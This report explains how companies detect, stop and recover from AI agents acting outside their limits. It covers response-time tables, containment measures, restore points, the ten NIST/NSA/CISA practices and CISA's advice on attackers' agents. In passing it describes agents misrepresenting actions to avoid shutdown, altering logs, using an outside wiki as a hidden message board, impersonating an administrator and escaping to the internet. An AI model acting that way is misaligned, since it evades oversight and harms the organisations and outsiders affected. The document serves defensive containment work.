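$$N = r\,(t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{shutdown}}) + r_{\text{left}}\,t_{\text{removal}}$$

where $r$ is the agent's rate of work, each $t$ is the length of a stage, and $r_{\text{left}}$ is the rate at which anything it left behind keeps working.

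Suppose an agent takes five actions a minute, about the average for the whole attack on Hugging Face, and a monitor reads the log once an hour. An alert then comes half an hour after the misuse, on average. During the day, staff need 20 minutes to investigate and decide what to do, but they don't start on a 2 a.m. alert until 9 a.m. The agent has also given work to one helper agent, which continues at the same pace until staff find it three hours later.

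| Stage | Daytime | Actions | Night | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful action to alert | 30 minutes | 150 | 30 minutes | 150 |
| Alert to decision | 20 minutes | 100 | 7 hours | 2,100 |
| Decision to shutdown | 2 minutes | 10 | 2 minutes | 10 |
| Removal of what remains | 3 hours | 900 | 3 hours | 900 |

Cutting the shutdown time to two seconds would prevent only about ten actions, while reading the log continuously could prevent 150. The wait for a decision matters most at night, and during the day the forgotten helper takes more actions than the agent itself.

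Detection has often been the slowest step in real incidents. AISI took three days to get an alert and less than an hour to end the runs, so detection took over 98% of the total time. Anthropic discovered one of its incidents about seven months after it happened. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that laboratories moved quickly to tighten restrictions after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. Microsoft makes a similar point about AI services with many users, where a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees one.

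The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, and most of what a misbehaving agent does may be harmless. But the £40,000 payment to a criminal is a single action, and however well the company responds afterwards, it can only try to get the money back. If one action can do serious and permanent damage, the company has to block it beforehand.

For other kinds of harm, limits set in advance give people time to respond. A three-day hold on payments to new accounts leaves plenty of time for the overnight response in the table, provided the monitor raises an alert. The table also suggests a cheap limit for companies with nobody on duty at night. They can let the agent read and draft overnight but hold its payments until morning.

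### What each way of stopping an agent leaves running

A company can stop an agent in several ways, and needs more than one of them. Smith (2026) argues in *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents* that kill switches no longer work, but that containment is still possible.

| Measure | What it stops | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the process | The agent's next step | Its credentials, helper agents and scheduled jobs |
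| Revoking credentials | New requests under the agent's login | The process itself, and passes that some services accept until they expire |
| Cutting network access | Contact with other systems | Requests that those systems have already accepted |
| Pausing dependent agents | Further use of the agent's output | Work they finished before the pause |
| Quarantining memory and messages | Later agents picking up the fault | Copies outside the company |

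Ending an agent's process may stop it only briefly, because many companies run software that automatically restarts a program after a crash. Someone has to turn off that software too.

Revoking a credential takes effect immediately only if the service checks with the issuer on every request. Some services instead accept any credential with a valid signature until it expires. If credentials last ten minutes, an agent acting at the rate in the example can take at most 50 more actions after revocation. Short-lived credentials also stop an agent even if no one notices a problem, as long as nothing renews them.

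Cutting the network does more to stop an agent that uses a commercial model over the internet, because the agent loses contact with the model as well as its tools and can't choose another step. But a bank that has already accepted a payment request will still process it.

The order of these measures matters because ending a process erases its working memory, which may contain evidence. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert about attackers who use AI agents, advises response teams to practise capturing memory, files and disk images quickly. A sensible sequence is to cut off the agent's network access and credentials, copy its memory, and only then end the process.

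None of these controls should depend on the agent's cooperation or be accessible to it. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid shutdown. An agent may also be unable to stop, as the early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was.

Whether an agent can be stopped in time depends largely on preparation. Saul (2026), who manages the team that helps Amazon Web Services' customers with security incidents, recommends that companies list an agent's keys, service accounts and delegation tokens before anything goes wrong. They should also work out what they can isolate without halting the business, and the consequences of doing nothing. In Saul's experience, teams that respond well have done this work in advance and are no faster than other teams.

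### Work that continues after the agent stops

An agent's work can outlast it in three ways, because the agent may have delegated it, scheduled it or published it.

Stopping an agent doesn't stop the work it has delegated, because the helper agents have their own processes and, in a well-run company, their own logins. Revoking one agent's credentials therefore doesn't affect the others. If an agent has handed work to four helpers and all five work at the same pace, stopping the first leaves 80% of the activity running. To find the rest, the company needs a record of who delegated what to whom. Tying each helper's permission to the original job would be safer still, because cancelling the job would then revoke every helper's permission.

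Work that an agent has scheduled in other systems can continue after the agent is stopped. The procurement agent might have told the bank on Monday to pay twelve invoices on Friday. If the company stops the agent on Wednesday, the bank will still pay them, because it holds valid orders from an authorised account. Mail rules and timed programs also keep running, so staff have to search for everything the agent set up, not just what it was doing when it stopped.

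What an agent publishes may be outside its company's control. The public registry removed Claude Mythos 5's harmful software package, but that didn't uninstall it from the fifteen outside systems that already had it. Moody (2026) describes OpenAI's agents using an old German-language wiki as a message board and impersonating an administrator. OpenAI could stop its agents, but somebody else owned the wiki. Later agents could have found and read the notes, as happened in AISI's tests.

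NIST, NSA and CISA advise model developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or run a model without monitoring. None of the measures in the table above would apply to a copy on someone else's machine. A company that rents a model doesn't hold the weights, so its agent can't leak them.

### Repairing the damage and restarting

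Recovery is easiest if the company planned for it when it chose what the agent could do. The company can reverse a change to the supplier file if the file keeps old versions, and it can recall a payment that is still on hold, but it can't recall an email. It can also have the system keep anything the agent deletes in an archive for 30 days, which uses some storage but allows the item to be restored during that time.

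For larger repairs, staff go back to a restore point, a copy of the data saved before the fault. With agents, it is often unclear when the fault began, because a doctored document can enter an agent's memory weeks before it affects a payment. If the company keeps backups for 30 days and the false entry is six weeks old, every backup contains it. Even with an older backup, a company that handles 24,000 invoices a year would have to check or re-enter about 2,800 from those six weeks. It would do better to keep separate histories for the agent's memory, the supplier file and the payments, so that it can restore one without losing work in the others.

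Staff also need a trustworthy record of what happened, since agents can delete logs or alter their own transcripts. CISA advises organisations to send their logs to a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. The agent's ordinary activity can add entries to such a record, but the agent can't edit or delete them.

Microsoft notes that problems can arise from the interaction of training data, later adjustments to the model, retrieved documents and the user's situation, so even with good records, an investigation may narrow down the contributing factors without isolating one defect. A company that waits for a full explanation before restarting its agent may never restart it.

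The company can instead test whether the new safeguards would hold if the fault came back. It can replay the job that went wrong in a sandbox, but a few clean replays prove little because agents vary between runs. If the fault recurs in one run out of ten, there is still a 12% chance that 20 replays will all be clean. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 29 replays. The company should also insert the harmful tool call directly into a sandbox run and confirm that the new limit blocks it.

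OpenAI's experience is a warning against restarting too soon. Its agents reached the public internet the day after it resumed its cybersecurity tests.

### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA organise their ten voluntary practices around the course of an incident, from preparation to reporting. They wrote the practices mainly for developers and testers, but say the practices may also apply to companies that use such agents. In its announcement, NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations using these systems to adopt the practices.

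Few of the practices have direct test results behind them.

| Practice | Kind of support |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Partly tested |
| 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Expert judgement |
| 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity | Tested, with mixed results |
| 4. Validating and securing the monitors | Tests show the need, but the remedy rests on judgement |
| 5. Collecting and analysing evidence | Judgement, backed by cases of altered records |
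| 6. Mitigation and shutdown | Judgement, backed by the cost of delay at OpenAI |
| 7. Verifying containment before resuming | Judgement, backed by OpenAI's failed restart |
| 8. Coordinating with affected parties | Judgement |
| 9. Notifying government | Judgement |
| 10. Sharing information publicly | Judgement, backed by one clear success |

The success in the last row is Anthropic's review of its own tests, which OpenAI's disclosure prompted.

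The first practice, which is the most detailed, includes least privilege, a strict list of permitted network addresses and a monitored gateway for the remaining traffic. Developers should use infrastructure once and discard it, restrict communication between agents to intended channels, and expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They should also write a policy that sets out the response to each kind of situation, enforce it with software, and build a way to block or terminate an agent quickly after an incident or a near-miss, meaning an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one.

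Access limits work well on benchmarks, but agents complete fewer tasks under them. Clear instructions about scope are also part of this practice, but the evidence for them is weaker, because the reminder in Anthropic's replays soon lost much of its effect. Tests of agents can't show how quickly a company would shut one down, because that depends on the company's staff and systems.

For the second practice, organisations should set severity scores, run drills, open a channel for reports from outsiders and work with independent auditors. The agencies list severity scores as future work, so each organisation has to devise its own for now. Drills have some indirect support from two simulated attacks that CISA ran, described in *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026). The results differed widely, and such a difference is hard to discover from written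 plans. The reporting channel might have helped less than it seems, because Hugging Face didn't know who was behind its intrusion when it disclosed it, so it wouldn't have known which company to contact.

Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the practices leave victims dangerously exposed. The table partly supports this complaint, because only the last three practices involve telling anyone outside the organisation, and a company that an agent attacks has to defend itself until it is told.

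The federal guidance described in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) is voluntary, but it is the government's most detailed on securing these tests. It recommends shutdown policies, and under it senior executives would be briefed on the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. Involving executives should make a careless restart less likely, but it could lengthen the decision stage, which was already the longest at night. The company could avoid this delay by letting junior staff stop an agent and requiring an executive's approval only to restart it.

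Johnson also reports complaints that OpenAI and Anthropic rely on a small circle of outside testers, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of hiring established security firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to handle. Johnson reads the guidance as a caution against relying on AI in this way. But the passage quoted is about testing the controls with both people and AI systems before using them, so an organisation could follow it and still leave the daily monitoring to AI.

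Other governments and researchers are producing similar advice. *U of T and Vector researchers create AI agent containment guidelines* (Kervin, 2026) reports on new Canadian federal recommendations for restricting agents' access and limiting the damage. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, argued for emergency protocols for much larger failures, in which human oversight can't adequately constrain an AI system. This advice is also mostly expert judgement, as expected when the incidents are so recent.

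### CISA's guidance on attackers' agents

CISA warned on 30 November 2026 that criminals had begun to use frameworks in which AI agents automate parts of a break-in. By November, it had responded to numerous such incidents in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. It found that the attackers use the same techniques against the same weaknesses as before, but faster and on more targets. These agents aren't rogue, since they do what the criminals want, but defenders still have to stop them before the harm spreads.

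The advice most relevant to that race is to name the owners of each system and authorise them in advance to take containment actions that the organisation has already tested. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) also highlights advance authorisation. In the earlier example, the agent took 2,100 actions during the wait. If an employee on night call could pause the agent without asking a manager, and took the same 20 minutes as the day staff, that would prevent 2,000 of those actions, more than any other change to the response.

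CISA also recommends watching for bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. These signs are better for detecting a fast intruder than an insider. For example, a procurement agent that approves one false invoice at its usual pace produces none of them.

The alert contains no measurements of how much each step helps. The NSA has tested some similar basics, such as prompt software updates and stronger logins. Its *Best Practices Guide for Cyber Hygiene* (2026) reports that these measures held up against AI-generated attack plans and weaknesses found by AI. This is useful evidence about outsiders trying to get in, but it doesn't apply to an agent that already has a valid login.

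Faster containment also needs people. Researchers at the security firm Palo Alto Networks warn that security teams will need structural changes to handle the workload (Jones, 2026, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*). The FBI's six-step programme, Countershift, is meant partly to speed up reporting, according to Zurier (2026, *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

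### When to stop an agent automatically

Software can remove the human decision altogether by stopping the agent as soon as the monitor raises an alert. The drawback is that rare misuse makes most alerts false. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average if

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,C$$

where $p$ is the share of alerts that are true, $L$ is the loss that the stop prevents and $C$ is the cost of stopping a harmless job. Rearranging gives the smallest share of true alerts that justifies the stop, $C/(C+L)$. The table assumes that a timely stop prevents a £40,000 fraud, and uses illustrative costs for three responses.

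| Automatic response | Cost if the alert is false | Alerts that must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one payment until someone checks it | £5 | 1 in 8,000 |
| End the agent's session and redo the job | £50 | 1 in 800 |
| Pause every connected agent for a day | £10,000 | 1 in 5 |

With the earlier figures of a million sessions a year and ten rogue ones, about one alert in 1,050 is true. At that rate, holding the payment is clearly worthwhile, ending the session is slightly too expensive, and pausing every agent is far too expensive. A company can therefore have software automatically take the cheap, reversible step at every alert and keep the expensive steps for stronger evidence, such as several independent alerts or the use of a decoy password.

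Stopping an agent by mistake can do more harm than it seems. An agent stopped halfway through a job may leave new bank details in the supplier file with no record of who confirmed them. An attacker who learns what triggers the alarm can set it off repeatedly to keep the company's agents idle. Holding individual actions instead of stopping the whole agent limits both problems, because the rest of the work continues.

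Weaker evidence is enough to justify stopping an agent when it could harm outsiders. Suppose stopping a hacking test by mistake costs a laboratory £2,000 in lost computing time, and a break-in at another company does £1 million of damage. The laboratory should stop the test automatically even if only one alert in 500 is true. But if it counts only its own £20,000 loss from the break-in, it will stop the test only if at least one alert in 11 is true. It will then let too many suspicious runs continue, and other companies will bear most of the loss.
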